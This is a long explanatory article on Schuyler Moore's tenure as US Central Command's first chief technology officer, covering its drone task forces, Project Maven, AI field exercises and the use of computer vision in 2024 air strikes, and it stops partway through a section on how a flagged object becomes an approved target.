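# Schuyler Moore on battlefield AI at US Central Command

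## Moore's path to Central Command and the first drone and AI trials, to early 2023

In October 2022 Schuyler Moore became the first chief technology officer of US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters that runs American military operations in the Middle East. She held the post for more than two years, before the Navy mobilised her as a reservist to serve overseas, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Announces New Chief Technology Officer* (2025). Her remarks matter because she spoke on the record about how a command engaged in real operations was using AI. In February 2024 she confirmed that computer vision, software that finds and classifies objects in images, had helped to find targets for US air strikes, the strongest public confirmation of such use until then. She was an advocate whose job was to get new technology into use, so her accounts of what worked should be checked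 against outside evidence where it exists.

### Commands that fight and services that buy

A combatant command directs military operations in one region or function. CENTCOM's region covers the Middle East, parts of Central and South Asia and part of North Africa. The Army, Navy and other armed services recruit and train the forces that a command uses, and buy most of their equipment. CENTCOM's commander can decide where a destroyer patrols, but not which destroyers the Navy builds.

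That division left Moore with more influence than money. Four months into the job, she explained on Building the Base, a podcast about the defence industry, how she thought a command could use that influence. Defence officials have long complained of a "valley of death", in which a company builds a prototype, demonstrates it, and never gets an order. Moore thought this happened because nobody who would use the product had asked for it. If operators tried a tool early and found that it helped, they would make the case for it to the service's requirements and purchasing staff, which few small companies have the means to do themselves. She also thought the command already had most of the legal authority it needed, and that the obstacle was often that nobody had tried a thing before.

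By September 2025, Moore's successor at CENTCOM, Joy Shanaberger, was taking this further by setting up a joint task force to draw technology from the services' experimental units and field it within 60 days, according to Breaking Defense's *US CENTCOM standing up Rapid Employment Joint Task Force* (2025).

### Computer vision, Project Maven and the Maven Smart System

Developers train a computer vision program on labelled images instead of writing rules for what a truck looks like. People mark each object of interest in a large collection of images and attach a label such as "truck" or "fishing boat". A neural network, a mathematical function with many adjustable values, takes in an image's pixels and predicts a label. A training program measures the gap between the prediction and the human label, adjusts the values slightly to narrow it, and repeats this many times across the whole collection.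 If the training goes well, the network can then classify objects in new images. It can only assign the classes that people labelled, though, and its accuracy can fall when new images differ from the training images in light, weather or camera angle.

The Pentagon began doing this at scale in April 2017, when the deputy defence secretary, Bob Work, set up Project Maven. Analysts had millions of hours of drone video, more than they could watch. According to the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year's End*, the first algorithms were to detect 38 classes of object, chosen for the fight against Islamic State, and the programme's chief, the Marine colonel Drew Cukor, hoped they would let one analyst do the work of two or three. Labelling the data, building the networks and collecting users' complaints all went on at once, as a December 2017 article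 in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described.

Early results were poor. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Hendrix (2026) interviewed the reporter Katrina Manson, who has written a history of the programme. Manson said the team's first algorithms, sent to Somalia, processed each video frame separately, so they might detect an object in one frame and miss it in the next, making the markings flicker on and off the screen. The software also flagged everything in view, and the analysts soon stopped using it. They started using it again only after a Maven specialist sat with them and adjusted how it displayed its detections. Eventually an algorithm detected a person hiding in bushes whom no human had spotted.

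The Maven Smart System is a separate thing, despite its similar name. Google first agreed to supply algorithms and a map-like display, then chose not to renew its contract after its employees protested. Cukor turned to the data-analysis company Palantir for the display, and the Smart System grew out of the pilot that followed. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes how soldiers can use the system to gather data from many sensors, run computer vision algorithms on the images, choose possible targets from the results and send a request up the chain of command for approval to strike. The system also shows friendly forces on a map and stores assessments of the damage after a strike. A Maven algorithm might put a box around a vehicle in a satellite image, and soldiers would then use the Smart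 System to take that detection through the steps that end in an attack or a decision not to attack. The algorithms in the system can come from several competing suppliers.

In 2017 Cukor told an audience that AI would not be selecting targets in combat any time soon, which was true of an algorithm that only detects objects. Manson told Hendrix that people involved also said publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting, but that her reporting showed targeting had been the intention.

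Moore's commander at CENTCOM, General Michael "Erik" Kurilla, had championed the Smart System when he led the Army's 18th Airborne Corps. Probasco found that he judged the developers by how efficiently the corps could find and strike targets, not by whether they met a software schedule. With the system, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched the performance of one from the 2003 Iraq war that had used more than 2,000. The comparison covers speed and staffing but gives little indication of how often either cell was wrong. Kurilla was still enthusiastic about the system when he took over CENTCOM in 2022. It has since spread to every combatant command, and in 2026 the Pentagon decided to make it a formal programme of record, according to CSET's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026).

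### From a school in Kabul to CENTCOM

Moore traces her interest in defence to 2013, when she took time out from Harvard to work at a girls' school in Kabul. She went because she cared about women's education. She told Building the Base that half the time the girls could not walk to school safely, and that some families withdrew their daughters under threat from the Taliban. She concluded that security came before the other things she wanted to work on. According to CENTCOM's *CENTCAST Episode 11* (2023), she left Harvard for a year to teach in Afghanistan. Her CV in NDIA's *Schuyler Moore* lists only two months in Kabul, July and August 2013, followed by weekly remote tutoring until 2018. Moore's own account explains the difference, as she says she took a year off, spent it at several organisations and finished in Kabul.

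After graduating she spent three years at a consultancy, where her work included a model that tracked more than 2,000 Pentagon purchasing and research programmes. She then worked as a research analyst at CSET, the centre that later published Probasco's study, and studied for a master's degree in technology and security at Georgetown.

Sources differ on her next job, at the Defense Innovation Board, a panel of outside experts that advises the secretary of defence. CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Hires Chief Technology Officer* (2022) lists her as the board's director of science and technology from 2019 to 2021, while CSET's *Schuyler Moore* lists her as a fellow. The NDIA CV gives the most precise account, with Moore as project lead from February 2019 and director from April 2020 to January 2021. Minutes of the board's March 2020 meeting list her among its non-voting staff, which fits the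 CV and shows that she worked for the board but was not a member. CENTCOM also credits her with a 2019 report on 5G telephone networks. A footnote from the Alliance for Securing Democracy lists Milo Medin and Gilman Louie as the report's authors, and Moore was the project lead.

In January 2021 Moore moved to the House of Representatives as a defence and foreign policy adviser, and in February she joined the Navy Reserve as an intelligence officer. For the House Armed Services Committee she wrote legislation meant to help the Pentagon adopt AI, according to Potomac Officers Club's *Schuyler Moore*. In March 2022 she became chief strategy officer of Task Force 59, a new Navy unit in Bahrain, and found more than $20 million in funding for it. CENTCOM announced on 4 October 2022 that it had hired her.

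By then she had seen the purchasing system as a budget analyst, an adviser and a drafter of laws. During seven months with Task Force 59 she saw it as its users do, and most of her stories come from that time.

### Three task forces

The Navy set up Task Force 59 in September 2021 to bring unmanned vessels and AI into its Middle East fleet. Its best-known craft is the Saildrone Explorer, which is 23 feet long and 16 feet tall, sails by wind and powers its sensors with solar energy. The first one went into the Gulf of Aqaba in December 2021 and stayed at sea for more than 30 days straight, according to the U.S. Navy's *NAVCENT Expands Unmanned Integration, Operates Saildrone in Arabian Gulf* (2022). Moore later spoke of more than 200 days. The task force also tried the Mantas T-12 and Devil Ray T-38 unmanned surface vessels. Its craft carried radars, cameras and other sensors, and some could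 send images back through the cloud.

By January 2023 the unit had run unmanned vessels for more than 30,000 hours and taken part in 11 bilateral and three large international exercises, according to Vice Admiral Brad Cooper, the commander of US naval forces in the region, in DefenseScoop's *Navy’s Task Force 59 reaches full operational capability* (2023). Shephard Media's *US aiming for 100-strong fleet of uncrewed vessels in Middle East* reports that Kurilla wanted a fleet of 100 unmanned surface and underwater vessels within a year, with partner countries providing at least 80. Neither man said how many smugglers the vessels had helped to catch, which would be a better test than hours run or planned fleet size.

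Moore explained the AI side at a Pentagon press briefing on 7 December 2022, transcribed in CENTCOM's *U.S. Central Command Chief Technology Officer Schuyler Moore* (2022). A computer vision program classified vessels in the incoming pictures as fishing boats, commercial ships or warships. A second program then compared their behaviour with the usual pattern. The Navy could send a crewed ship to look more closely at, for example, a fishing boat with no visible fishing gear on deck in waters where people seldom fish. She compared the old method, a lone destroyer patrolling the Red Sea, to one police car covering all of California. She also volunteered that many vessels working for Iran are not warships and do not fly its flag, so their appearance does little to help an algorithm identify them.

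The Air Force's Task Force 99 started on 13 October 2022 at Al Udeid Air Base in Qatar with eight airmen, whose skills ranged from intelligence analysis to metalwork, according to Trudell in *AFCENT’s innovation Task Force 99 establishes ops, HQ*. Kurilla wanted it to do in the air what Task Force 59 was doing at sea, using small drones with interchangeable payloads. DefenseScoop's *US Central Command’s new Task Force 99 begins drone operations* (2023) reported that it had begun evaluating its drones in operations by February 2023.

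The Army's Task Force 39 followed in November 2022. It focused mainly on defence against small drones, but also worked on self-driving transport vehicles and border sensors. This description comes from an article that U.S. Army Central (2023) generated with ChatGPT as a sign of its commitment to new technology, which it disclosed in a notice at the top.

The Navy at first used its vessels only for surveillance. Air & Space Forces Magazine described them in December 2022 as unarmed and commercially available. Task Force 59 later fired live munitions from a Devil Ray at a training target, according to NAVCENT's *Task Force 59 Launches New Unmanned Task Group 59.1*. By August 2026, CENTCOM was forming a multinational task force of one-way attack drones (CENTCOM, 2026).

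### Testing where the equipment will be used

Moore also made her fullest case for field experiments at the December briefing. She argued that the people who will use a new technology should try it where they will use it, against the threats they will face there, before anyone depends on it in a fight. The CENTCOM region had heat, sand, salt and wind that a test range in the United States could not offer, as well as threats from pirates, weapons smugglers and Iranian drones. She treated exercises as sprints, with about 90 days to improve a tool before the next trial.

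Moore's best illustration of why exercises matter was an embarrassing moment at Task Force 59. A new device was ready to leave the pier, and she and her colleagues had discussed it with its engineers. Just before departure, the director of operations asked whether it was waterproof, and the engineers said nothing. Moore's point was that an exercise is the right time to find out that nobody has an answer. A checklist would have found this fault with less effort, but it is less likely to catch faults that nobody thinks to list.

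Live threats were harder to replace. Radar operators defending a base may see too many contacts for one person to pick out the dangerous ones. Moore wanted software that could set most of them aside with, say, 90 per cent confidence and leave the three or four that mattered. CENTCOM's crews could test such tools against live threats every day. She did not say how often the software might set aside a real attacker, which is the error rate that matters most to a crew under attack.

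A reporter asked what happens when an experiment against a real threat fails. Moore cited the Saildrone that an Iranian warship had towed away that summer. The Navy lost cameras worth a couple of hundred dollars but no sensitive data, and began considering how to wipe a captured sensor remotely. (Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that Iranian vessels took two Saildrones, in September, and returned them without their cameras.) She said operators supervise a system closely at first, then less as it proves reliable. That reasoning suits a cheap, unarmed boat better than software that helps choose targets, where a failure may kill someone and may not be obvious when it happens.

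Another reporter asked her directly whether AI had a part in the "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it. Moore first described using AI on historical data to learn what normal traffic looks like. When he pressed her, she said that a human would always make the decision to strike. He asked again whether AI was involved in the process, and she replied that it informed the decision by helping to filter the contacts, with "a layer of human decision making on top of that". Moore thus acknowledged, fourteen months before she confirmed AI's role in air strikes, that it could narrow down what the person making the decision looked at.

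Sergeant Mickey Reeve of the Massachusetts Army National Guard sat beside Moore at the briefing. While serving in a counter-drone team at Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia, he had written a training simulator in his spare time. In October it had won Innovation Oasis, CENTCOM's first contest for inventions by its own people. Bases defend themselves with several counter-drone systems from different makers, each with its own display. Reeve's program combined these in a single picture and let a crew practise defending its own base against simulated attacks, setting the size, speed and payload of the incoming drones. Earlier simulators had tended to cover one type of drone. Moore said Reeve had managed what designers outside the region had not, and she took this as clear evidence for involving the people closest to a problem.

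The trainer is only one case, and it had won a contest. Nothing Reeve described involved AI, so the trainer supports Moore's view of who should design tools but is little evidence of how well AI performs in the field. Task Force 39 and the Army Software Factory, a unit of military programmers in Texas, took on turning it into a finished product. Moore aimed to have it ready in 90 days, in time for Red Sands, a travelling programme of counter-drone trials, according to DefenseScoop's *Centcom to test new counter-drone training software at Red Sands* (2022). The task force was still developing it in February 2023.

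### Tuna boats and the complete solution

Moore thought that users knew the problem best, but that the answer would usually come from a company, often one that had never considered selling to the military. She told Building the Base that the Pentagon would always need to develop some technology itself because it was too sensitive or too specialised for anyone else. But the private sector no longer followed the Pentagon's lead, as it had with inventions such as GPS. Most advanced technology now came from commercial firms, she said, and the department had to behave like one customer among many.

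Task Force 59 was looking for long-endurance drones and ways to monitor large areas of sea. It found both at a tuna-fishing company, which flew such drones and collected data from buoys. Searching the ocean for fish is evidently similar to searching it for smugglers, and the company had already paid to solve the engineering problems. Moore expected similar finds in agriculture, where firms monitor large, sparsely populated areas, and in mining, where communications are difficult. She did not name the tuna company or say what the Navy later bought.

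She was much less enthusiastic about firms that offered an AI system to detect every suspicious act in the region, whether on land, on water or underwater. The command knew that no model could do that, and the promise made her trust the seller less. She preferred a company that could reliably spot a tanker behaving oddly and would work with another that could tell when a ship had switched off or faked its tracking signal. At the December briefing she had made the same point about counter-drone equipment. Vendors kept promising a "magic solution", she said, but the only one she had found was to combine several tools.

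Project Maven's history mostly supports Moore's argument for many small suppliers. Cukor had warned in 2017 that no single black box would deliver the AI the government needed, and Probasco counted at least 21 companies that helped to build the Smart System. But someone has to combine their work, and Palantir became the main supplier of the interface and of the software that moves a target from one desk to the next. A command can replace a detection algorithm fairly easily, but replacing the system through which all its staff work is a bigger undertaking, and Moore did not address this in her argument.

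Moore told the podcast's hosts that to find out which tools were worth having, she would seat a software engineer with the staff of a targeting cell to watch how much they did by hand. In one case, a computer vision algorithm cut the time an analyst needed to review a stretch of drone video from eight hours to 45 minutes. CENTCOM's next large chance to try this approach was Scarlet Dragon Oasis, an exercise with simulated strikes that it had scheduled for the end of January 2023.

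## How Moore tested AI, and the limits she reported, 2023 to 2024

Scarlet Dragon Oasis brought more than 400 people into an operations centre at Fort Bragg, North Carolina, while participating forces dropped live munitions, but Moore was more interested in the software. Algorithms picked out rocket launchers for intelligence analysts, sometimes in images from synthetic aperture radar, which works at night and through cloud. Other software helped targeting teams pass work along. In *To prepare for digital warfare, the military must run more digital exercises*, Moore (2023) argued that troops should practise with software as they do with weapons, by using it, telling the developers what is wrong with it, and then using the new version. By then CENTCOM was starting its own series of software exercises, Digital Falcon Oasis, run from its headquarters in Tampa, Florida.

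### One workflow at a time

Moore explained the method most fully on 13 September 2024, at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. According to the transcript, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight* (2024), she looked for technology that the command could have in use within 12 months, or 24 if it was exceptional. This favoured software but also allowed equipment already on the market, such as Task Force 59's boats.

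Moore began with a single workflow, targeting, because it had clear limits and its users were easy to identify. She thought the Pentagon's plan to connect the sensors and commanders of every service, called Combined Joint All-Domain Command and Control, was far too big to build towards directly. Developers asked the targeting staff how they normally worked and built a tool around their answers. Since CENTCOM was carrying out real strikes, staff could run the tool alongside the old process of PDFs, emails and phone calls, and switch over once they thought it was ready. Targeting also required knowing whether the right munitions were in place, so logistics came next, followed by planning.

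Moore told DefenseScoop, in *What's next for Centcom's Digital Falcon Oasis experiment series*, that before each round she collected from each directorate the jobs that staff most wanted the engineers to do. Staff in Tampa and at subordinate headquarters in South Carolina, Qatar, Kuwait and Bahrain then logged in, used the tools and gave feedback at the end of the day. At first the users and engineers hardly understood each other, so Moore's team had to translate. She wanted blunt feedback, and if someone called a tool the worst they had ever used, she was glad to find out before the command had spent five years on it. The engineers revised the tool, and staff tried it again about 90 days later.

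Moore considered a tool successful if a user said it saved time, made them safer, or helped them carry out the mission better. Gathering the data in one place or delivering the software did not count as success on its own. Some of this fits the slogan "fail fast," which Justin Fanelli, the Navy's acting chief technology officer, used at CSIS when talking about low-risk pilot projects.

These questions are good for finding software that nobody wants, which Moore had complained about since her first months in the job, but much worse for finding software that makes mistakes. A targeting officer knows at once when a four-hour job takes a minute, but may never find out that the tool left something off a list. Moore's favourite example of success was a targeteer who said that moving data from one network to another had once taken four hours and 50 people, and now took one click. That saves a lot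 of clerical work, but it need not involve any AI. Much of what Digital Falcon Oasis tested was ordinary workflow software, so its successes are weaker evidence about AI than they might seem.

### A thousand targets in a day

In mid-2023 the exercise had a harder goal, to find, prioritise, approve and neutralise more than 1,000 threatening targets within 24 hours. Moore said in *‘This capability didn’t exist 30 days ago’* that the morning briefing included an engineering update on which tools were new and what the developers would work on next. After later briefings, the director of operations stopped the exercise and told everyone to "break the fourth wall", and staff discussed where the software had fallen short. Developers often had a fix running within hours, but some complaints turned out to concern policy or procedure, which developers could not fix.

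CENTCOM set the same challenge in the autumn. Moore and Brigadier General John Cogbill wrote in Defense One's *‘Everything you see is live’ as CENTCOM shifts to digital tools* (2023) that by then staff could use more than 150 live data feeds, and an analyst could open the video from a drone over the Gulf in three clicks. They had come to think that adoption of a tool depended on live data. A ground commander cannot use placeholder numbers to decide which base needs fuel, and staff who have only practised with them will drop the software in a crisis.

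Moore and Cogbill hinted that the command had met the challenge, but they did not report a score or say how many of the approved targets would have been mistakes. The number of mistakes matters because measuring targets per day rewards speed and counts wrong targets the same as right ones.

The tools had a more realistic test after Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023 and CENTCOM's own operations soon intensified. Moore's team stood back and watched which tools staff used. Use of the targeting tools doubled overnight, she told DefenseScoop, and the command had to rework the computing infrastructure that supported them. Staff put other tools aside as not ready for real operations. This is better evidence than an exercise can give, because staff were free to choose their tools and had a lot to lose by choosing badly, but Moore is the only source for it. By September 2024 she doubted that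 "exercise" was still the right word for the series, because staff were using the same software every day. She was also having the series written into the command's formal schedule so that it would continue after she left.

### Desert Guardian and the problem of too many screens

Digital Falcon Oasis measured whether staff found a tool useful. Desert Guardian, a counter-drone exercise, measured whether equipment from different makers could exchange data.

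Outside Sergeant Reeve's training simulator, each sensor in a base's defence centre still usually had its own screen. Operators spent some of the few minutes they had to deal with an incoming drone running between displays or shouting to each other. They had told Moore that another excellent sensor would make their lives worse if it brought another screen. So although CENTCOM tested how well each sensor could detect drones, she told the CSIS audience that the main test was whether it could pass data to another company's screen. The sensor's maker had to explain the format of its messages, and the screen's maker had to document its programming interfaces, the rules other software follows to connect to it. Alex Miller, chief technology officer to the Army's chief of staff, said companies that refused to share such documents could leave.

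CENTCOM asked for proposals in June 2024, according to C4ISRNET's *US Central Command to demo integrated counter drone sensors this fall* (2024). The companies spent a week working out the connections, and soldiers of the 10th Mountain Division then tested the integrated system against mock enemy drones at Fort Drum, New York, from 30 September to 4 October. Colonel Nate Huston, CENTCOM's director of innovation, said that more than a dozen new and old sensors fed one interface, according to C-UAS Hub's *BlueHalo announces participation in U.S. CENTCOM’s recent Desert Guardian 1.0 exercise* (2025).

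The dashboard took two weeks to build. A member of Moore's office told Defense One (*How to build a multi-sensor anti-drone dashboard in just two weeks*, 2024) that most Pentagon systems need 18 to 24 months to integrate anything. The comparison somewhat favours the exercise, because the longer figure covers official programmes that go through the full purchasing and development process, while Desert Guardian produced a demonstration that CENTCOM was not yet ready to send to the Middle East. CENTCOM's officers had also spent time beforehand calming companies' fears about their intellectual property. Still, the result suggests that much of the usual delay is not technical.

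Moore left the harder problem for a second round, when the data from Fort Drum would be used to help soldiers tag a contact as hostile or not more quickly. In January 2024 a drone had killed three American soldiers in Jordan, and the Wall Street Journal reported that air defence troops had mistaken it for a friendly one. A single screen would help prevent such mistakes only if the information on it clearly distinguished hostile drones from friendly ones.

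### Desert Sentry and the tyres on the wings

Desert Sentry was the series most directly about AI. It tested whether an analyst with no machine learning training could build a working computer vision model without an engineer's help.

An example from Michael Foster, CENTCOM's chief data officer, shows why Moore asked it. He gave the example in DefenseScoop's *Why Centcom wants ‘self-service’ computer vision for warfighters*, and Moore repeated it at CSIS. Photographs from the war in Ukraine showed Russian bombers with car tyres laid across their wings. Foster presumed that the tyres were meant to defeat AI that was looking for bombers. A model trained on overhead pictures of bare-winged aircraft learns their outline and surface pattern. The tyres disrupt both, so the model may no longer recognise an aircraft that is still obvious to a person.

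The remedy is to collect pictures of aircraft with tyres laid on them, label them, and retrain the model. Moore asked her audience to imagine a model that its developers update twice a year. If the tyres appear at a random point between updates, the wait for the next one averages three months and could be as long as six. The day after the update, an enemy ground crew could replace the tyres with something else in an afternoon, and the wait would start again.

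CENTCOM therefore wanted staff to be able to build a usable new model within seven days. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), which ran the competition with CENTCOM, listed the required functions in *CENTCOM Desert Sentry*. The platform had to take in images and video, manage the labelling, enlarge a small set of labelled examples by adding altered copies, train the model, score it on images it had not trained on, and export it as a self-contained package that would run with no outside connection.

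The required scores included precision, the share of the model's detections that are correct, and recall, the share of the real objects that it detects. The tyres show why both are needed. Suppose 20 bombers stand on an airfield, most of them with tyres on their wings, and the model marks ten objects, nine of which are bombers. Its precision is 90 per cent (9/10), but its recall is only 45 per cent (9/20). The F1 score, which CDAO also asked for, is twice the product of precision and recall divided by their sum, or 60 per cent in this case. An analyst who looks only at the marked objects will find nearly all of them right and may not suspect that 11 bombers are missing. A self-service platform cannot help until somebody notices the gap, so people still have to check some of the images that the model has passed over.

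Updating a model every seven days may also be too slow. Moore gave DefenseScoop a second example, in which an adversary changes cars every day and a model good at finding a red Toyota must suddenly find a white van. She thought the larger models that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency supplied through Maven did very well when the target stayed the same, and she did not propose to replace them. Desert Sentry was meant to fill the gaps between their updates.

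About 100 companies applied. CENTCOM and its partners chose five, which were to give their software to five groups of users in October 2024 and have no contact with them during the trial. The moderator at CSIS said this seemed to contradict everything Moore had said about keeping engineers and users together. Moore answered that it depended on what was being tested, and that engineers should sit beside users when the aim is to improve a tool or see how accurate a model can be. But someone at a forward base might have no engineer to ask, and a trial with an engineer in the room would not show whether that person could use the software alone. The users would grade the software mainly on ease of use, and the vendors would get their comments afterwards. Moore called the idea a hypothesis and said "maybe we're wrong".

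Neither CENTCOM nor the companies have published the users' grades or the models' scores, so it is unknown whether analysts working alone made good models. The only known winner is Raft, a Virginia software company. It announced on 22 January 2026 that CDAO had awarded it an agreement for Desert Sentry after a five-day contest that CENTCOM hosted "last fall" (Soldier Systems, *Raft Awarded Contract for Desert Sentry to Accelerate Operator-Centric AI*, 2026). Read literally, that means autumn 2025, a year after the trial Moore described and months after she had left. The contest may have been a later round, or the first trial may have been delayed. Raft says its product lets operators refresh a model in days, as CENTCOM had asked, but gives no accuracy figures. The award shows that the Pentagon thought the idea was worth paying for.

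### Networks, data and immature models

Moore had been describing AI's limits at CENTCOM since well before these trials. In April 2023 she told an industry audience that developers tend to see data as the limit on a model, but that in the field the limit was more often the network. Defense One's *What's Holding Up the US Military's Use of AI?* quotes her on models with "exquisite capabilities" that the command could not use because it lacked the computing power, or because they did not run on a network of the right classification. Everything after a broken link stopped, whether the link ran from a sensor to the analysis centre or from the centre back to the headquarters that had to decide.

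CENTCOM also had problems with data. It had no sensors over much of the sea and so nothing to train a model on there, which was one reason for the task forces' long-endurance boats and drones. Elsewhere it had more data than anyone could analyse in time, scattered across networks at different classification levels. Moore thought industry could not solve these problems for the Pentagon. Her 90-day exercises were partly a way to find them, since a team that tries to send live data quickly learns where the data gets stuck.

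She also mentioned in passing that CENTCOM was using computer vision to help with targeting, but did not say whether she meant in exercises or operations. The remark attracted much less notice than her confirmation, ten months later, that computer vision had played a part in specific air strikes.

By November her main concern was the models themselves. In a webinar on the 28th, part of the Middle East Institute's *MEI Defense Leadership Series* (2023), she called AI one of the "less mature technologies" available and said its performance was "still quite up and down". Washington Technology's *AI's military use is limited by maturity concerns, CENTCOM official says* reported that she thought AI suited simple workflows where staff were confident in the tool, or tasks where they had a good chance of noticing errors. She said that in a conflict, officials would more often than not put it aside,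 or use it only where they were very sure of the risks.

This is hard to reconcile with what she said three months later, when she told Bloomberg News that CENTCOM had started using Maven's algorithms in real operations after 7 October. That shift was already under way at the time of the webinar. The most likely explanation is that she regarded computer vision as one of the select exceptions. Computer vision partly meets her second condition, because an analyst can look at a marked object and see that it is a lorry and not a rocket launcher. It doesn't meet the condition for objects the model never marks, such as the bombers covered with tyres.

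### The recommendation engine

Late in 2023, CENTCOM tried AI on a task in which mistakes are harder to see. It tested recommendation engines, software that proposes the order in which to attack targets or the weapon to use on each. In exercises, these systems "frequently fell short" of humans at both, Moore said in Bloomberg News' *US Used AI to Help Find Middle East Targets for Airstrikes*.

This was predictably harder than finding launchers. People can label thousands of pictures in advance by whether they contain a launcher, but there is no comparable set of correct answers for the best order of attack. To recommend an order, software needs estimates of how much each target matters, how likely each weapon is to destroy it, what else the explosion would damage, and which weapons the command may need tomorrow. Staff carry much of this in their heads, and some of it changes with the commander's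 intentions. Even if an engine did the arithmetic perfectly, it could give bad advice because one of those estimates was out of date.

Moore's admission is more credible because she had every reason to present her command's experiments as successes. But it is a single remark, and CENTCOM has not published the trial behind it. CENTCOM has not said how many recommendations the engine made or how many people competed with it, and "frequently" could mean a fifth of the time or most of it. Nor has it named the software or its supplier, or said whether the engine followed fixed rules or had learned from past decisions. The most important missing detail is how the recommendations were scored. If the judges marked each one by how closely it matched the staff's own choice, the engine could at best have tied with the staff. If they simulated the attacks and compared the damage, the engine could have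 beaten the staff, and its failure to do so would be stronger evidence of its limits. It is also unclear whether the engine and the humans had the same information, and whether the humans had a time limit.

CENTCOM continued to pursue recommendation engines. Foster (2024), in *Applications for Decision Advantage*, a set of slides from 20 February 2024, listed them among the command's AI projects, along with computer vision and the detection of unusual movements. The slide, which carried the motto "Metrics matter!", included no metrics. The 2023 result is a poor guide to later software because, as Manson told Hendrix, the Maven Smart System was using large language models as well as computer vision by 2026. CENTCOM has published no comparable trial of the language models.

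## Computer vision in the strikes on Iraq, Syria and the Houthis, October 2023 to February 2024

CENTCOM was already using computer vision in real operations while its recommendation engines were falling short in exercises. Moore disclosed this in an interview with Bloomberg News, which The National carried on 26 February 2024 as *US used AI to find targets for strikes on Syria and Yemen*. Until then, the military had acknowledged using such algorithms for intelligence work, but not to find targets that it then bombed.

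CENTCOM tried out Project Maven's algorithms in exercises for a year, on images from satellites and other sources, before using them in operations after 7 October 2023. Moore called the change "a pretty seamless shift". Drew Cukor, Maven's first chief, would probably not have waited a year. Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare* that Cukor pushed the military to use barely tested systems in live wars because he thought they could improve only there. CENTCOM's staff at least knew the software before they depended on it, though Moore did not say how accurate it had to be before the switch.

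It is unclear what CENTCOM used Maven for in the first few months. Iranian-backed militias began attacking American troops in Iraq and Syria almost daily in mid-October, and the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of northern Yemen, then began attacking ships in the Red Sea. Moore said her command had had "more opportunities to target in the last 60 to 90 days" and was looking for "an awful lot" of rocket launchers. But the strikes that Bloomberg linked to her account all took place in February 2024.

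### The strikes of 2 February

On 28 January 2024 a drone hit Tower 22, an outpost in north-east Jordan, and killed three US soldiers. It also wounded dozens of others, according to John Kirby, the National Security Council spokesman, in the White House's *On-the-Record Press Call on U.S. Military Operations in the Middle East* (2024). The United States blamed Iranian-backed militias. Five days after the attack, US bombers and fighters struck seven facilities, three in Iraq and four in Syria, in about half an hour. They hit more than 85 targets with more than 125 precision munitions, according to a CENTCOM statement (2024). The facilities included command and intelligence centres, supply sites, and stores of rockets, missiles and drones. The Pentagon said the strikes killed 40 militants, according to Myers (2024) in *40 militants killed in strikes on Iraq and Syria, Pentagon says*.

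Bloomberg reported that Maven's algorithms had "helped to narrow down targets for more than 85 US air strikes". It quoted Moore making a narrower claim, that the command had been using computer vision "to identify where there might be threats". Eighty-five is roughly the number of targets in the whole operation, or about 12 at each facility, and Moore did not say how many of them an algorithm had marked. Algorithms may have marked nearly all of them, or only a few vehicles in compounds that intelligence officers already knew well.

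In 2026 journalists asked CENTCOM about a strike that had killed a student in Iraq that night. A spokesperson replied that the command had "no way of knowing" whether it was one of the 85 strikes Moore had described, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

AI may not have been essential to this operation. A weapons depot stays where it is, so analysts can study it for months. Kirby said the United States had chosen the targets on "clear, irrefutable evidence" that they were connected to attacks on Americans (Fortune, 2024), but he would not describe the evidence. Computer vision can pick out buildings and count the lorries outside them, but overhead images rarely show which militia is using a building or what orders its commanders have given. Evidence of that kind probably came from other sources, such as intercepted communications.

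The number of targets was also manageable without AI. An official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the United States could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000. The 2 February strikes were roughly within the old limit, and the planners had five days to prepare.

Two defence officials told CNN (2024) that the strikes had destroyed or "functionally damaged" 84 of 85 targets. This figure measures how well the weapons worked. If analysts had mistaken an ordinary warehouse for a missile store, its destruction would still have counted as a success.

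### Launchers in Yemen and boats in the Red Sea

AI is more likely to have made a difference against the Houthis. Moore said it had helped to identify rocket launchers in Yemen and surface vessels in the Red Sea, and CENTCOM reported destroying several of each during February. "The benefit that you get from algorithms is speed," she told Bloomberg, as quoted by Airwars. A launcher mounted on a lorry may be in the open only briefly before it fires and drives away, so it matters a great deal that an analyst finds the right image in ten minutes rather than the next morning.

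On 3 February, the day after the strikes on Iraq and Syria, the United States and its allies hit 36 Houthi targets at 13 locations. The targets included launchers, radars and deeply buried weapons stores. Officials at a Pentagon briefing said initial assessments showed 35 of them destroyed or functionally damaged. Myers reported that CENTCOM carried out four more strikes on Houthi missile sites and drones over the next few days. Moore did not say which of these operations used Maven's detections. The later strikes fit her account better than the strikes on buried stores do, because an algorithm that searches images cannot detect objects underground.

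Small boats carrying explosives are harder to identify than launchers, which have a distinctive shape, because they can look much like fishing boats. Moore made the same point about vessels working for Iran at her December 2022 briefing, where she described a second program for detecting unusual behaviour. She did not tell Bloomberg whether CENTCOM was using something similar against the Houthis, or whether it used computer vision only to find the boats and relied on people to work out what the boats were doing.

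### From a point of interest to an approved target

At CSIS in September 2024, Moore described the stages of targeting. The process starts with a "point of interest", something that may pose a threat. In target development, staff establish whether it is a valid military target. They then nominate it, and more organisations examine the same information before it is approved or rejected. Moore did not say at CSIS which of these stages used AI, but she partly answered that question in her Bloomberg interview.

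Suppose a satellite photographs a lorry carrying a long metal frame, parked beside a farmhouse near Yemen's Red Sea coast. A Maven algorithm trained on pictures of launchers classifies the lorry as a launcher, and a yellow box appears around it on an analyst's screen. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* describes this display. Moore confirmed that CENTCOM was using AI for this identification step.

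The lorry is now only a point of interest. Staff have reason to be careful with such terms. Manson explained in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that when American officers helped Ukraine find Russian forces in 2022, they passed on what they called "points of information", which were meant to fall just short of the legal definition of a target.

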